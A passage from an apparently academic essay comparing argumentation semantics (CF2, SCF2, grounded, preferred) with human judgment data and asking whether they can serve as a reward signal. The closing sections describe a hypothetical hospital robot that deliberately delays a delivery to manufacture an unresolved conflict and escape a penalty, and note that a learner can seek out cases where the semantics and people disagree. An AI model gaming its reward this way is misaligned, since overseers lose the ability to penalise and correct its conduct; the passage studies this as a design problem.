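CF2 did badly on one graph, which contained a ring of six arguments. CF2 allows opposite members of such a ring to be accepted together, so it left two arguments outside the ring undecided. Preferred semantics rejected one of them and accepted the other. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2023) reports that 33% of the judgments from the 27 students agreed with CF2 and 60% with preferred semantics. Probably only about half of the students saw this graph. Still, the result supports the objection that CF2 handles long even rings badly, the same flaw that let the hospital robot escape a penalty in an earlier example.

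Cramer and van der Torre propose a semantics, SCF2, that avoids the problem. It deletes self-attacking arguments, then works through the components as CF2 does. It must also accept any argument with no accepted attacker, unless that argument or one of its attackers is in an odd cycle. SCF2 matched the island data better than CF2 or grounded semantics, but the difference was not significant. Since these experiments helped motivate SCF2, a fair test would need new participants and graphs.

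Grounded semantics was the worst predictor in 2018 but one of the two best in 2019. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that the island task was harder and led more students to answer cautiously, but they haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, the best semantics for predicting people's verdicts depends on how difficult they find the case. Neither experiment tested stable semantics, because it sometimes has no extension.

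### Credulous acceptance, floating conclusions and moral content

Cramer and Guillaume's experiments can't show how people handle the simplest unresolved conflict, where two arguments attack each other, because the researchers instructed students to mark both arguments as undecided. Students also had to give one verdict per argument, which the researchers compared with skeptical acceptance. They never asked whether an argument deserves some credit for belonging to one reasonable position. The experiments in *Enumerating Preferred Extensions* (2018) come closer to that question. People's understanding of several preferred extensions tended to agree with a probabilistic semantics, and they used heuristics similar to the ones they use for probabilities. This may fit averaging over extensions better than either skeptical or credulous acceptance.

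The amylase case is good evidence that people without special training will accept some floating conclusions. However, the two laboratories disagree only about whether the enzyme is active, which is no reason to doubt that it is an enzyme. Horty's yacht example is harder because the conflict casts doubt on both letters. One of Rahwan and colleagues' four floating sets has a similar problem. One alibi places Stephen at dinner with his family at the time of a crime, and the other places him at a football stadium. On Prakken's view, this contradiction should discredit both alibis. Rahwan and colleagues averaged the ratings over all four sets, so their results don't show whether participants trusted Stephen less than they trusted the claims about Cody.

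Testing the yacht example on the general public would also be useful for psychology. Bonnefon argues in *Reinstatement, floating conclusions, and the credulity of mental model reasoning* that an established theory of how people reason makes counterintuitive predictions about floating conclusions because it is too credulous.

There is very little evidence about moral arguments. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues included one set about animal testing:

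- **A**: animal testing should be banned, because animals have a right not to be harmed.
- **B**: they have no such right, because they differ greatly from humans.
- **C**: they do not differ greatly from humans, because their anatomy, physiology and behaviour resemble ours.

The ratings for this set were similar to those for the other sets, but each participant saw only four of the eight. The standard semantics also all accept A here, so the result can't be evidence for one over another. None of these experiments compares the semantics on a moral dispute where they disagree.

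Moral content would also make background beliefs harder to control. People may reject an argument because they know an objection that the researchers left out. A fictional setting like the island can reduce this problem, but in a moral dispute, people's existing convictions are part of what the designer wants the reward to reflect. If people's judgments differ from the results of a semantics, the graph may be missing arguments, and in that case changing the semantics would be the wrong fix.

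The way arguments are presented also affects how people judge them. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic gave 96 people arguments either as text alone or with a diagram, and those with the diagram complied better with formal principles. The island students may likewise have matched the semantics more closely because they could see the attacks, whereas people who judge a robot's conduct normally have no such diagram.

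### Whether people's mistakes count against a semantics

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues doubt that such experiments should decide between semantics. In their view, Dung's theory is about which arguments people *should* accept, not which ones persuade them. People often reason badly about probabilities, but this doesn't refute probability theory. Similarly, students who leave an argument undecided when preferred semantics accepts it may be wrong. Researchers can instead judge a semantics by general principles. For example, Caminada asks in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* what minimum requirements any treatment of reinstatement must meet.

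CF2 matches people's answers well, but Cramer and Guillaume point out that it can violate closure under strict rules when arguments have internal structure. This plausible norm requires anyone who accepts the premises of an exceptionless rule to accept its conclusion. A judge that violated it could accept that a patient is a minor and that no minor can consent, but not that this patient can't consent. Even if many people reasoned this way, a designer would have good reason not to copy them.

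Rahwan and colleagues argue that the principles come from researchers' intuitions, so experiments on a wider group are a useful check. Mistakes are also harder to identify in formal argumentation than in probability. Researchers largely agree on the rules of probability, but formal argumentation has several competing norms, as Guillaume and colleagues note, so a student who departs from grounded semantics may be correctly following preferred semantics. When experts disagree, as they do about odd rings, other people's considered judgments seem to be legitimate evidence, though they should count for less when people are confused or merely being cautious.

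Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues describe a compromise that Prakken has defended, under which a theory of good reasoning should use concepts that people find natural, so that they can follow it without too much difficulty, but may still differ from how they actually reason. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, found that people's verdicts on arguments in plain English matched a formal theory in most cases, which suggests that such theories are at least somewhat natural to people. The claim that people's verdicts identify the correct semantics is much stronger.

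### From agreement to reward

The objection about norms is weaker if the designer only wants to predict human verdicts, because the reward should then reproduce people's mistakes too. Even so, a semantics that predicts those verdicts well could be a poor training signal, because the agreement rates are averages over graphs that researchers chose, and a learner can seek out the cases where the semantics and people disagree.

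The hospital robot, for example, sets off late to make its delivery urgent. The island students' instructions would have led them to mark both the argument from urgency and the norm against entering the patient's room as undecided. Grounded semantics and skeptical CF2 also leave both undecided, so the robot receives no penalty. But the students might well condemn the robot if they knew it had delayed on purpose.

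Participants judged arguments rather than conduct, and nobody in the experiments had created an argument to escape a penalty. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would train a robot's policy under each semantics and collect the disputes that the robot seeks out or causes. They would then tell people how each dispute arose, ask them to rate what the robot did, and compare those ratings with the rewards it received.
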